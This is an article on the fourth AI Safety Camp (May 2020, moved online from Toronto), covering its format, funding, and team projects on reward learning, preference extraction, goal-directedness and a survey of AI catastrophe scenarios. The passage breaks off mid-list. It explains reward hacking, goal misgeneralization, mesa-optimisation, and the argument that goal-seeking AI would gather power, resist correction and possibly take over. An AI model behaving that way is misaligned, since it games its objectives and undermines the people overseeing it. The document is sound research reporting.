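# The fourth AI Safety Camp (2020): planned for Toronto, held online

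## How a camp planned for Toronto came to be held online

The fourth AI Safety Camp, held from 1 to 10 May 2020, was a research event for people starting careers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The organisers had planned to hold it in Toronto, but because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the 24 participants worked together over video in six teams.

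Volunteers founded AI Safety Camp (AISC), the programme behind the event, and its first camp took place in April 2018. Each small team tries to make progress on one research question about the risks of AI in a limited time. Linda Linsefors came up with the idea while looking for other people to do safety research with. According to AISC's report on the first edition, Linsefors went to a conference in London in November 2017 to find a "multiplayer solution" that would also help others in the same position. A core team of organisers formed within a week, mostly through a Facebook group.

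The founders wanted to address a shortage of experienced researchers with time to train the many people who wanted to work on AI safety. Supervising newcomers one by one takes up many hours of an expert's time. The founders thought beginners could do much of the training with each other and then go to an expert with a concrete proposal. The camp therefore has no teachers, and its founders stressed that it is not a summer school. It is for people who already think AI is dangerous and want to find out whether they can do the research. Not every member of a team needs research experience, as long as the team as a whole knows enough to start.

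### The format from Gran Canaria to Madrid

Three camps took place in Europe before the Toronto plan. The first, in Gran Canaria in April 2018, set the pattern for later camps. The second was in a village near Prague in October 2018, and the third was in Madrid in April and May 2019.

Applicants sent in a form and then had an interview call. Those who passed the interview proposed topics and noted which ones they would like to work on, then formed teams around the most popular topics in a further series of calls. The organisers accepted people on the condition that they find a team, which left applicants uncertain of their place. Choosing people, topics and teams at the same time was also hard for everyone to follow. One team of five split in two because its topic was too small for five people, and the organisers recommended a limit of four people per team from then on.

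The teams then met online for about six weeks to prepare, so that nobody would have to spend the camp itself reading papers. Each team chose how to use the time: some divided up a reading list, and others wrote a research proposal and got comments from senior researchers such as Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans. Getting those comments took some luck, because senior researchers were slow to answer emails and the organisers could not approach the right ones until the teams had settled on their topics, by which time it was late to ask. The teams ended up having to find their own advisers.

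The research sprint followed, roughly ten days of full-time work in one building. In Gran Canaria it went like this:

- The teams arrived on day 1, worked through days 2 and 3, and presented their research ideas to each other on day 4, with half the day off.
- Days 5 and 6 mixed research with support sessions. In "research ducking" people explain a problem aloud to a partner, and in a Hamming circle a small group takes turns on the biggest problem each member faces.
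- Day 7 was free. Days 8 and 9 were mostly research, with a session on careers.
- On day 10 the teams presented their results, and on day 11 they filled in feedback forms and went home.

The rest was informal. Participants used a blackboard in the dining room to plan their own activities, such as yoga, beach walks and a talk on the game-playing program AlphaZero. Two experienced workshop mentors were available to anyone who had trouble with their team or wanted to vent. The support sessions had benefits but took daylight hours away from research, so the organisers suggested making them optional and moving them to the evening.

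Prague and Madrid kept this outline. In AI Safety Camp's feedback report on the Prague edition, a participant described it as "similar to a hackathon for research projects". The grant application for Madrid, reproduced in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report, describes several weeks of online collaboration and then nine days in person, with expert advisers helping to make the proposals tractable. So by the time Toronto was planned, a good part of every camp already happened online, and the sprint was the part that needed a house.

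### The Toronto plan and its grant

In their call for applications, the organisers presented the Toronto camp as the first in North America, after three in Europe. They invited early-career AI researchers and people hoping to switch from other fields, and promised them "real, publishable research" on technical or policy questions. The camp was planned for early May 2020, and attendance, including room and board, would be free. The organisers extended the application deadline to 19 January.

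The money for room and board came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of the effective altruism movement and supports work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. In November 2019 the fund paid out 29,000 dollars for the Toronto camp, its third grant to the AI Safety Camp. Fund manager Oliver Habryka (2019) wrote that the basic reasoning for the grant had mostly not changed, that more past participants had now answered questions about the camp and their responses were "overall, quite positive", and that programmes of this type had come to seem more important.

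That basic reasoning goes back to the two earlier grants. In spring 2019 the fund gave 25,000 dollars for the Madrid camp. Habryka had heard broadly good things from past participants and thought the cost small next to the likely benefit, but worried about conflict between people living together for days, and about talented newcomers leaving with a poor opinion of the field. By the summer Habryka had more doubts. Of all the grants Habryka recommended in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, the 41,000 dollars for the camp was the most uncertain. Habryka had little evidence of how the last two camps had gone, and worried mainly that participants got too little feedback and mentoring from experienced researchers. Habryka added that the fund would not pay for another camp without a much closer look.

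Going by the published reasons, the November grant only partly followed such a look. Asking more participants was a step, but people can enjoy a camp and still produce research that no expert comments on, which had been the worry in August. Both earlier write-ups also relied on the scarcity of openings for new researchers in Europe, an argument that did not apply to a camp in Toronto. The November write-up does not address this. It was a busy round, and Habryka said at the top of the page that the explanations were shorter than usual.

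The same page lists the grant under two names, "AI Safety Camp Toronto" and "AI Safety Camp #5", although the organisers call the event the fourth camp. The number five almost certainly comes from the August grant. The applicants had asked for that money to run "the 4th AI Safety Camp", but then renamed their event the AI Safety Research Program and changed its format. According to the program's *AISRP 2019* page, it ran from October 2019 to March 2020, with a workshop near Oxford to choose projects and a retreat near Prague. Toronto is the fifth camp if that program is counted, but the AISC organisers leave it out and so call Toronto the fourth.

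### Moving the sprint online

The organisers must have given up on Toronto by mid-April 2020. On 18 April the *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar* (2019), a list of events in the field that one volunteer updated every month, gave the camp's location as "cyberspace" and noted that the in-person event was cancelled and that the organisers were doing their best to put together a virtual one. The entry lacks the tag that marked that day's changes, so the news may have been some weeks old. Even so, the organisers had little time, as the camp opened less than two weeks after 18 April.

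Seven people ran the camp: Cynthia Yoon, Nix Goldowsky-Dill, Sebastian Kosch, JJ Hepburn, Andrew Player, Remmelt Ellen and Colin Bested. Only Ellen had organised an earlier edition, according to AI Safety Camp's record of its first ten camps. Kosch had been on a team in Madrid. Such turnover was normal for AISC. Most of the Gran Canaria organisers were exhausted when their camp ended, and some of their participants took over for Prague. In 2020, though, a mostly new group had to rebuild the central part of the programme at short notice.

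The online camp kept much of the original plan. It still took place in early May and lasted ten days, and it still had a preparation phase, mentors, and small teams that each worked on one question. Their projects ranged from machine-learning experiments on human preferences to a survey on how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Participants met in virtual rooms on Lifesize, a video-conferencing service, rather than in person. If the preparation phase was like the six weeks of the first camp, the teams had been working together online since mid-March, and the sprint would have been a more intense version of that work.

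Participants no longer lived under one roof, so they lost the shared meals, the blackboard in the dining room, and the chance to run into a mentor in the corridor or get talking with someone from another team. They were also at home, with whatever else was going on there in the spring of 2020. Other organisers had to move online too. A co-founder of the camp had planned an unconference on technical AI safety (a meeting whose programme comes from the participants) in Blackpool for that month, and held it online instead. *I am excited to announce Web-TAISU! May 13-17, 2020* (2020) described roughly the same format as the previous year's in-person meeting, but with shorter days.

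Habryka's fears in the spring of 2019 had been mostly about a residential event, where a quarrel or something worse can do lasting damage. Moving the camp online made that much less likely. The later concern about too little mentoring applied just as much online.

### Who came and what it cost

The camp was smaller than the one before it. AI Safety Camp's record has these figures for the first four editions:

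| Edition | Applicants | Accepted | Took part | Teams | Spent | Per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Canaria, April 2018 | 31 | 27 | 20 | 5 | €11,572 | €579 |
| Near Prague, October 2018 | 57 | 37 | 27 | 10 | €14,762 | €547 |
| Madrid, April–May 2019 | 69 | 40 | 28 | 9 | about €20,986 | €750 |
| Online, May 2020 | 36 | 32 | 24 | 6 | $11,162 | $465 |

Applications fell by almost half, from 69 to 36. The extended deadline was 19 January, well before the pandemic led most people in Europe or North America to change their plans. Unless the organisers took many late applications, the drop was a response to the Toronto plan, not to the pandemic or the move online. The distance may have put off the Europeans who had filled the first three camps, or too few people in North America may have heard about the camp. Either could explain why the deadline was extended.

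With fewer applicants, the organisers could be less selective. They held 31 interviews and accepted 32 people, nearly nine in ten of those who applied, compared with fewer than six in ten for Madrid. It is unclear how they came to accept one more person than they interviewed, but small mismatches are common in these counts. For the first camp, the 2018 report and the later record differ by one on the number of applicants and by two on the number accepted. Eight of the 32 did not take part. A similar share, about a quarter, dropped out of earlier editions, so the change of plan does not seem to have driven away an unusual number of people. The remaining 24 formed six teams, averaging four people each, the maximum team size the first organisers had recommended.

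Cancelling the trip left most of the budget unspent. The organisers had planned to spend 40,253 dollars and had raised 40,014. If that total includes the fund's whole grant, about 11,000 dollars came from elsewhere, though no other donor is on record. They spent 11,162 dollars, or 465 per participant, which was a little over a quarter of what they had raised. The other 28,852 dollars stayed in the bank.

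At 465 dollars a head, the camp still cost rather a lot for one without beds or food. That is about 430 euros at the May 2020 exchange rate, only a fifth less than the 547 euros per person that the organisers spent on the second camp, when they had a venue to pay for. The record has no breakdown. The sum could be explained by lost deposits in Toronto, pay for organisers or some other cost that a later online edition avoided. The sixth camp, in 2022, reported operating costs of 67 dollars per participant.

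The organisers paid for the whole of the fifth camp with money left over from the grant for room and board in Canada, so that grant funded two online camps. They raised no new money for the fifth camp, spent 10,191 dollars on its 22 participants, and still had about 18,660 dollars afterwards, enough for a third online camp at the same cost.

### The camp after 2020

The fifth camp was planned online from the start, which let its organisers drop the ten-day block. It ran from January to May 2021 as what AI Safety Camp's summary of the teams' work calls a "4-month virtual camp", with bursts of intensive coworking and a final weekend of presentations. The sixth, in the first half of 2022, spread the work out further. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* gives the time required as one hour on a normal workday and seven on a weekend sprint day. Mentors now proposed the problems and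 supervised the work, whereas participants in the early camps had chosen their own topics. The sixth camp drew 229 applicants, more than six times as many as the fourth.

AISC met in person once more, from 9 to 18 October 2022, when eleven people gathered at Louti, near Prague, where the second camp had been held. This edition was by invitation only, and a twelfth participant worked remotely. It cost around 2,000 dollars per participant, more than four times the 2020 figure, even though, because of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the organisers did not pay the stipends they had committed to.

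Since then every edition up to the eleventh has been online. According to AI Safety Camp's announcement, people applied to the eighth, in 2023, to join projects that the organisers had already selected. It had 65 team members, and the tenth, in 2025, had 156. The eleventh ran from January to April 2026, and AI Safety Camp's call for project leads describes a format very different from that of the Gran Canaria camp. Someone with research experience proposes a project, improves it with the organisers' help, picks a team from the applicants, and guides it for three months. Teams meet weekly and arrange their own hours, and the lead must work at least ten hours a week. In early 2026 the organisers were raising money for a twelfth edition, also remote. The Toronto announcement promised a camp in North America, but no edition since has been held there.

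## The teams that ran experiments on learning what people want

Two teams at the fourth camp ran experiments on how a machine can learn what people want. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and gets a number (the reward) for how well it has done. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In a video game the reward can be the score, but most tasks have no score, and a formula written by hand can reward the wrong behavior. For example, an agent rewarded for cleaning up broken glass may collect the most reward by breaking more glass to clean up.

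Reward learning replaces the formula with a second neural network, the reward model. People give feedback, often by picking the better of two examples of behaviour, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the behaviour they prefer. The agent then trains on those scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents this way on Atari games and simulated robots, using human comparisons of short clips. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned the approach into a research plan for getting agents to do what their users intend.

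A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, but the agent will do whatever scores highest. If the model gives a high score to something unfamiliar that people would hate, training steers the agent towards it. The scores don't reveal the problem because they stay high. A more capable agent is also better at finding such errors. Safety therefore depends partly on whether a reward model still works in situations that its training examples did not cover.

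### A reward model for games with new levels

Anton Makiievskyi, Liang Zhou and Max Chiswick set out to test this. Most earlier experiments had used Atari games, which repeat the same levels in the same order, so agents might have done well by memorizing them. The team switched to Procgen, a set of 16 simple games from OpenAI that can generate endless new levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) had used it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to show how badly agents can overfit. Some agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

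The team chose T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) to learn the reward. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. T-REX needs only a small set of demonstrations at the start, ranked from worst to best, whereas the method of Christiano and colleagues needs people to keep answering questions while the agent trains. The demonstrations can all be poor, because the model learns what makes one better than another and can extrapolate past the best of them.

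The reward model $\hat r$ gives a score to each state $s$, which in a video game is roughly what is on the screen. Adding up the scores over a whole demonstration $\tau$ gives its predicted total. T-REX turns the totals of two demonstrations into a probability that the second is better:

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}$$

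Training adjusts the model to make this probability as high as possible whenever $\tau_j$ really does rank above $\tau_i$.

Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations per Atari game, which makes only 66 pairs. To get more training data, T-REX cuts the demonstrations into snippets and compares pairs of snippets, using 6,000 pairs for most games. Each snippet takes its rank from the demonstration it came from, so bad play from a better demonstration can rank above good play from a worse one. Despite these noisy labels, the agents beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout they averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32.

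The team rewrote the core of T-REX to work with Procgen and picked four games that differ a lot in play. In Coinrun the player dodges enemies to reach a coin, and in Fruitbot the player eats fruit and avoids everything else. Starpilot is a shooting game, and in Bigfish a small fish grows by eating others. In Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick's *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, a draft from July 2020, the experiment has four steps:

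1. Train agents on each game with the real score, using a standard algorithm called PPO, and save copies of them at various stages of training.
2. Let saved agents of random quality play, to produce 2,000 demonstrations per game, each on a different level. The team kept 1,500 for training and 500 for testing.
3. Train a reward model on ranked demonstrations and test it on levels it has not seen.
4. Train a new agent on the reward model's scores in place of the real ones.

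The ranking came from the game's own score rather than from people. The score also gave the team a true answer to check the reward model against.

They trained models on nine different numbers of demonstrations, from 9 to 1,000, and repeated each run five times with different random seeds. They expected models trained on few demonstrations to overfit and models trained on many to do better. They measured the correlation between predicted and true reward, as well as accuracy, meaning how often the model could tell which of two snippets came from the higher-scoring game. The researcher Adam Gleave sent them EPIC, an unpublished method for evaluating reward models, but they could not get it to work with their code after a few days of trying.

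#### What went wrong

The models' accuracy was decent, so they had learned something, but the correlations were poor and some were strongly negative. A few exploratory attempts to train new agents on the learned rewards went very poorly. The draft has placeholders instead of plots and gives no figures, so readers can't tell how bad the correlations were or whether more demonstrations helped.

The team's plots showed that the models predicted negative reward at the beginning of a game and increasing reward as time went on, a pattern the team called the "U" shape. It suggested that the models had learned little about the games beyond a rule that later is better. Such a rule can still get many comparisons right, because if better players survive longer, a random snippet from a good game will tend to come from later on. That would explain how accuracy could be decent when the predictions did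 not track the points. The team was unsure how the models could detect how much time had passed on levels that were not in their training data, but suspected that the models used the background images, of which Procgen has a fixed number.

Part of the problem may lie in T-REX itself. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues chose pairs of snippets so that the one from the better demonstration never started earlier than the one from the worse. They found that this improved performance, and thought one likely reason was that it encourages rewards that rise with progress in the game. But a reward based only on elapsed time would also rank every such pair correctly, unless both snippets started at the same moment. If the team kept this rule when they rewrote the code, their training data encouraged the model to track time. The draft does not mention the rule.

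The team even doubted that T-REX agents ever learn much more than to survive longer. The original paper offers some support for this, since its reward model for Pong ended up rewarding long games with no clear winner. But I would not extend that doubt to the paper's robot experiments, because every demonstration in them ran for 1,000 steps.

 Agents for the simulated HalfCheetah robot still travelled further than the best demonstration, and longer survival cannot explain that.

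To find the fault, the team labeled each snippet using the true reward earned within it, which the model would not normally have, rather than the rank of the whole game. Performance improved a lot in various games. This suggests that the network could learn rewards from the screen, and that much of the trouble came from the noisy labels. True rewards don't solve the problem in practice, though, because someone who has only ranked whole demonstrations cannot supply them for every few seconds of play.

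Even with true snippet rewards, the reward model did not learn the penalties in Fruitbot, where the player loses points for picking up things like eggs and ice cream. The predicted reward went up when the player ate fruit, as it should, but did not go down when the player hit the wrong items. An agent trained on this model would have no reason to avoid them. The team first guessed that the demonstrations contained too few examples of penalties, because trained agents mostly avoid them. This explanation did not satisfy them, since they had deliberately included poor players, and adding more in a preliminary test did not help. They also could not rule out a bug.

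The draft doesn't establish whether the new levels caused the poor performance. To test this, the team needed to run the same code on games with fixed levels, where T-REX was known to work. They had begun making fixed sequences of Procgen levels but had no solid results, and they had planned a test on Atari but not run it. The experiment therefore shows only that this version of T-REX did badly on Procgen, not that reward learning fails to generalise.

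The team had little time for a project like this. According to Cobbe and colleagues, training one agent on one Procgen game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor at full difficulty, or 3 hours on the easy setting, and every proper test of a reward model requires training another agent. In hindsight, the team saw advantages in starting with one of the older, simpler methods. On the page for their code, also called *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, they list two reward-learning methods and explain that they had no time for more.

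### Reading preferences out of a trained agent

The second team, Mislav Juric, Taylor Kulp-McDowall, Arun Raja, Riccardo Volpato and Nevan Wichers, tried to learn what people want with less human feedback. They hypothesized that an agent that trains around people has to learn something about what those people want, even if its own reward doesn't depend on their wishes. If so, that information should be somewhere in the agent's neural network, and a reward model could start from it instead of learning everything from human labels. Because the agent has seen far more situations than any person could label, what it has learned about human preferences might also generalize better to new situations.

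The idea came from a paper that a member of the team had published three months before the camp. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) used a small grid world in which an agent collects apples. If the agent takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking apples back. The agent can scare the human off with an electric fence, but it loses reward at every step the fence is on. The best strategy is therefore to switch the fence on just before the human loses patience, which requires the agent to keep track of the human's mood.

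Wichers then used only 50 labelled examples to train a small network to predict whether the human was content. Its input was the agent's activations, the numbers inside the agent's neural network as it plays. The network scored an AUC of 0.93, against 0.80 for one that saw only the image of the grid world. AUC is the chance that a predictor rates a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As a control, Wichers also tested an agent that lost nothing when the human took its apples. That agent's activations gave an AUC of only 0.79, which suggests that an agent learns about the human only when it needs to.

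At the camp, the team tried more methods of extracting the preferences and added a second environment. In the simplest method, fine-tuning, they put new layers on top of part of the agent's network and trained the result on the labels. They also tried compressing the activations first, and searching for a part of the network that predicts preferences by itself. The baseline was again a network that received only the environment as input.

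The second environment used the shooting game Doom. The agent could move left or right and fire, a monster played the simulated human, and there was also an infected marine. The predictor had to tell whether the "human" was attacking the agent or the marine. *Extraction of human preferences* (2021), the post in which the team reported its results, gives the AUC for each method, averaged over ten runs with 50 training examples each. The first column has the earlier figures from Wichers for comparison:

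| Method | Grid world, earlier paper | Grid world, camp team | Doom, camp team |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network or layers on the agent's activations | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Environment only (baseline) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Compressed activations | 0.92 | 0.82 | – |
| Part of the agent's network | – | 0.73 | 0.75 |

In the grid world, the advantage of using the agent shrank from 0.13 to 0.02, and in Doom it disappeared. The fine-tuned network did about as well as the one in the earlier paper, but the baseline rose from 0.80 to 0.89 with the same number of labels, so much of the original gap may have come from a weak baseline. The post gives no error bars, so the remaining 0.02 could be noise. The team concluded that the direction did not seem promising and stopped.

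Their hypothesis could still be true, because the experiments tested it only narrowly. A monster's current target is a strange thing to call a preference. It is also visible on the screen, so a network can learn it directly from there, and the agent's knowledge adds little. One reader of the post suggested that the idea needs an environment of moderate difficulty, where the preference is too subtle to learn from a few labelled images but the agent has still learned it. Juric agreed, thought the grid world was probably too easy, and said the team had chosen its preferences mostly by intuition. The team had started a version in the strategy game StarCraft II, but training there was unstable and expensive, and they dropped it after the Doom results.

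Wichers had also proposed training an agent on the extracted preferences, extracting better ones from the improved agent, and repeating the process. The published results cover only the predictors' accuracy, so this loop remained a proposal.

### What later work found about rewards and goals

Researchers kept using T-REX despite the camp team's doubts. *TROFI* (2025), for example, uses it to learn a reward from a few ranked demonstrations and then label a much larger set of recorded behaviour. But later work confirmed that a learned reward can look better than it is. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues pointed out that researchers usually judge a reward model by the agent that trained alongside it. They froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch, much as the camp team did in the last step of its experiment, and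 the new agent often scored poorly on the true reward.

In the HalfCheetah task, giving the original agent more training between rounds of feedback improved that agent but made the new agent worse. McKinney and colleagues think this happened because the feedback became almost entirely about good behaviour, which left the reward model poorly prepared to score an agent that was just starting to learn. This explanation resembles the camp team's first guess about Fruitbot. In a toy environment with two rooms, single reward models sometimes gave very high scores to places the data hardly covered, and averaging five models removed these failures. McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging may not work at larger scale.

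An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. A team from the fifth AI Safety Camp, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using Coinrun, a Procgen game. In ordinary Coinrun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The team trained agents with the true reward and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, because they had learned to go right. The team calls this goal misgeneralization and considers it potentially more dangerous than ordinary failure, because the agent keeps all its skill while pursuing the wrong goal.

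This also shows a limit of the fourth camp's test. New Coinrun levels have new layouts, but the coin stays at the end, so time elapsed, distance covered and closeness to the coin all rise together. A reward model that had learned any of these could pass on unseen levels. Distinguishing them requires some levels where they don't rise together, but not many. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

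Both fixes rely on the designers knowing in advance what the agent might confuse. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) tried a method that doesn't require this knowledge. Its agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end, then kept learning in the changed levels without any information about reward. It turned back for coins in a situation where a standard agent got stuck. The standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, barely more than the 56 percent for an agent that ignored the coin.

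By 2026 researchers could partly predict which goal an agent would pick up. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026; Jason Ross Brown, not the Daniel Brown of T-REX) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some of them with one target and then another. They then tested the agents on pairs of objects that had not been used in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and scores fitted to some of the choices predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time, so a preference for shape or colour in one set-up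 is a poor guide to another. Brown and Young's model of how goals develop during training predicted behaviour well, even for kinds of training that had not been used to fit it, though only in these simple mazes.

The preference-extraction idea is related to later work on large language models, which developers often train with human feedback. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains small networks, called probes, to estimate from a model's activations what feedback an output would have received, and compares the estimates with the real feedback to check whether the model learned the right preferences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* uses probes to predict the model's own preferences between tasks, whereas the camp team was looking for the preferences of the people around the model. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with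 the preferences inferred from the model's choices, and 0.82 on topics that the probe had not trained on.

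## The teams that worked on concepts and strategy

Two other teams at the fourth camp did no machine learning. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang tried to define what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett began a project that became a survey of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe.

### Why it matters whether an AI has goals

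One well-known argument for AI risk assumes that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach once the system is switched off. A capable system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction, even if nobody designed it to do either. The argument applies only to systems that have goals, so it gives little reason to worry about a program that translates one sentence at a time and aims at nothing beyond that. Deciding whether it applies to a particular AI requires judging the system's goal-directedness, the degree to which its behaviour is best explained by its pursuing a goal.

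*AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes the problem of mesa-optimisation, in which the algorithm that trains an AI produces an agent that itself optimises. This inner agent may have a goal that its designers did not choose, so it has to be aligned as well. The review also lists arguments for AI risk that do not depend on mesa-optimisation. For example, AI might "lock in" some state of the world before people have solved the relevant philosophical problems.

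### Trying hard and playing badly

A common account of goal-directedness is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which a system has a goal if treating it as though it had one gives accurate and efficient predictions of what it does. Shimi (2020), in *Focus: you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals*, agreed with this but objected that some people also predict that the system will achieve its goal. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, usually wins, so it seems natural to say that it aims at winning. AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program, but it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped trying to win.

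Competence still matters a little, since someone who plays badly enough may not be trying at all. But Shimi wanted a measure of how much a system is trying, whether or not it succeeds, and called this measure focus. It compares the system with agents that reinforcement learning has trained towards the goal. The system is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives an action for each state, and the goal is a set of states $G$. The calculation goes as follows:

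1. Define a reward of 1 for every state in $G$ and 0 for every other state.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning can produce with this reward. This set, $\mathrm{Pol}_G$, includes policies from the middle of training as well as the best ones.
3. Choose a distance $d$ between policies. If they never act at random, this can be the number of states in which they choose different actions.
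4. Find the distance from the system to the set. The smaller it is, the greater the focus.

Taking the distance to a set as the distance to its nearest member, this gives

$$\text{focus}(\pi, G) \propto \frac{1}{\min_{\pi' \in \mathrm{Pol}_G} d(\pi, \pi')}$$

Suppose an agent stands at the left end of a corridor of ten squares and the goal is to leave by the right end. A fully trained policy steps right on every square. Another agent does the same except on the fourth square, where it steps left. It moves back and forth between the third and fourth squares and never gets out, so it would score zero on a measure of competence. But its focus is high because it differs from the trained policy on only one of the ten squares, whereas an agent that always steps left differs on all ten.

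The example is simple because it uses only the fully trained policy. Shimi also wanted to include weaker policies, so that a bad player could count as focused. But if any amount of training were enough, including none, every policy could be treated as an untrained starting point. Every system, even the agent that always steps left, would then be maximally focused on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough for the algorithm to have updated its estimate for every state at least once.

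Another difficulty is that some goals are too easy. If $G$ contains all possible states, every policy achieves it perfectly and so has maximal focus. Shimi proposed giving less weight to goals that contain many states, so that modest focus on a demanding goal would count for more than perfect focus on a trivial one. In the comments, Shimi suggested a weight inversely proportional to the number of states in the goal.

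### Objections to the definition

The most damaging criticism concerned the minimum amount of training. One commenter pointed out that an agent that had visited every position in Go would be extremely capable. Requiring this would exclude the bad players that the measure was meant to include. A looser version required only that the algorithm's estimates change somehow, but an agent could meet it with hardly any useful learning. Shimi gave up the condition and had no replacement.

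The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, questioned the choice of learning algorithm. Shimi had hoped to use a single one, such as SARSA. In its basic form, SARSA keeps a table with separate entries for each state, so what it learns in one state does not carry over to others. People usually expect a system with a goal to keep pursuing it in unfamiliar situations, and policies from such a table would not. Allowing every possible algorithm would not work either, because someone could write one that outputs a fixed, arbitrary policy whenever the goal is $G$ and learns normally otherwise. Any behaviour would then count as focused on $G$. Shimi agreed that excluding such policies was the main problem and began to doubt that reinforcement learning was the right basis, but still believed that focus could be computed somehow.

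Other readers showed that focus can fail to distinguish between goals. In one example, an agent in a chain of 100 states can either move on to the next state or return to the start. One agent is trained to reach state 50 and another to reach state 51. They behave differently only at state 50, where the first returns to the start and the second moves on, so each has nearly maximal focus on the other's goal. Shimi thought it might be impossible to distinguish these two goals by behaviour.

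The commenter had a related objection about goals of the form "A or B", and did not want to describe a system that fetches bananas as maximally focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". The commenter suggested defining a goal across many environments and using the system's lowest score in any of them. The tests would then include a house with no bananas and a chessboard with a win one move away. Shimi liked the idea but replied that a system is always at least as focused on a larger goal as on a smaller goal inside it, so the weighting against easy goals was still necessary.

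That reply seems too strong. If A is at the left end of a corridor and B is at the right, and training favours earlier rewards, as it usually does, an agent trained on "A or B" will learn to go to the nearer end. An agent that pursues only A goes left from every square, which is the wrong way for "A or B" in the right-hand half, so its focus on "A or B" can be lower than its focus on A. Varying the environment would therefore help more than Shimi allowed. The goal of the Coinrun agents in the fifth camp's experiment was ambiguous in the same way until the team moved the coin.

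Two objections were about what happens inside the system. One reader thought a real agent must know it is pursuing a goal, because knowing this helps keep it on target. Shimi answered that this might be true of agency, which the team treated as separate from goal-directedness. The team did distinguish between sources of directedness. A system may direct itself, be built to behave in a certain way, or be a mesa-optimiser, which directs itself but got its initial direction from training. These differences do not affect focus. Another reader warned that a tiny change inside a neural network can completely change its behaviour, which would make distances between policies misleading. This objection does not apply to Shimi's distance, which compares only the actions.

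One commenter described an alternative from their own paper. It assumes that an agent with limited computing power searches ahead for a plan and, if the search runs out before reaching the goal, heads for the most promising state it has found. Such an agent can fail because it misjudges which states are promising or because it searches too little. This separates competence from effort much as Shimi wanted, without needing a collection of every policy that training could produce. Shimi wrote that the paper seemed to cleanly handle "what I was vaguely pointing at".

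### From a formula to a research programme

Shimi, Collman and Campolo kept working together after the camp and published a sequence of posts called *Understanding Goal Directedness*. In the discussion of *Focus*, Shimi mentioned they were already reading papers and blog posts for a thorough review of the subject. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* appeared in January 2021, after posts on what success in the research would look like and on why goal-directedness matters. A post on applications followed in August 2021. The team thus proposed a measure before surveying the existing ideas. That order was probably sensible, since the main part of the camp lasted ten days and a concrete formula gave readers something to criticize.

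Researchers can now learn a good deal about an AI system's goals without a general definition. In their 2026 maze experiments, for example, Brown and Young inferred goals from the agents' choices between objects in new combinations. This is close to the suggestion of testing a goal across environments. Their method compares candidate goals the experimenters picked, whereas focus was meant to apply to any system and any set of states.

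### A survey on how AI could go wrong

The other team wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers had in mind. The early accounts of AI risk came from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Others had since criticised these accounts and proposed alternatives, often only in blog posts, and it was no longer clear which accounts the experts believed. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers in August 2020, three months after the camp, and reported the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They credit both the camp and a summer research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as the survey's origins. Shimi and two of the camp's organisers, JJ Hepburn and Nix Goldowsky-Dill, gave feedback on it.

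They wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety or governance, such as FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five replied, or 56 percent. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

- "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book of 2014: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
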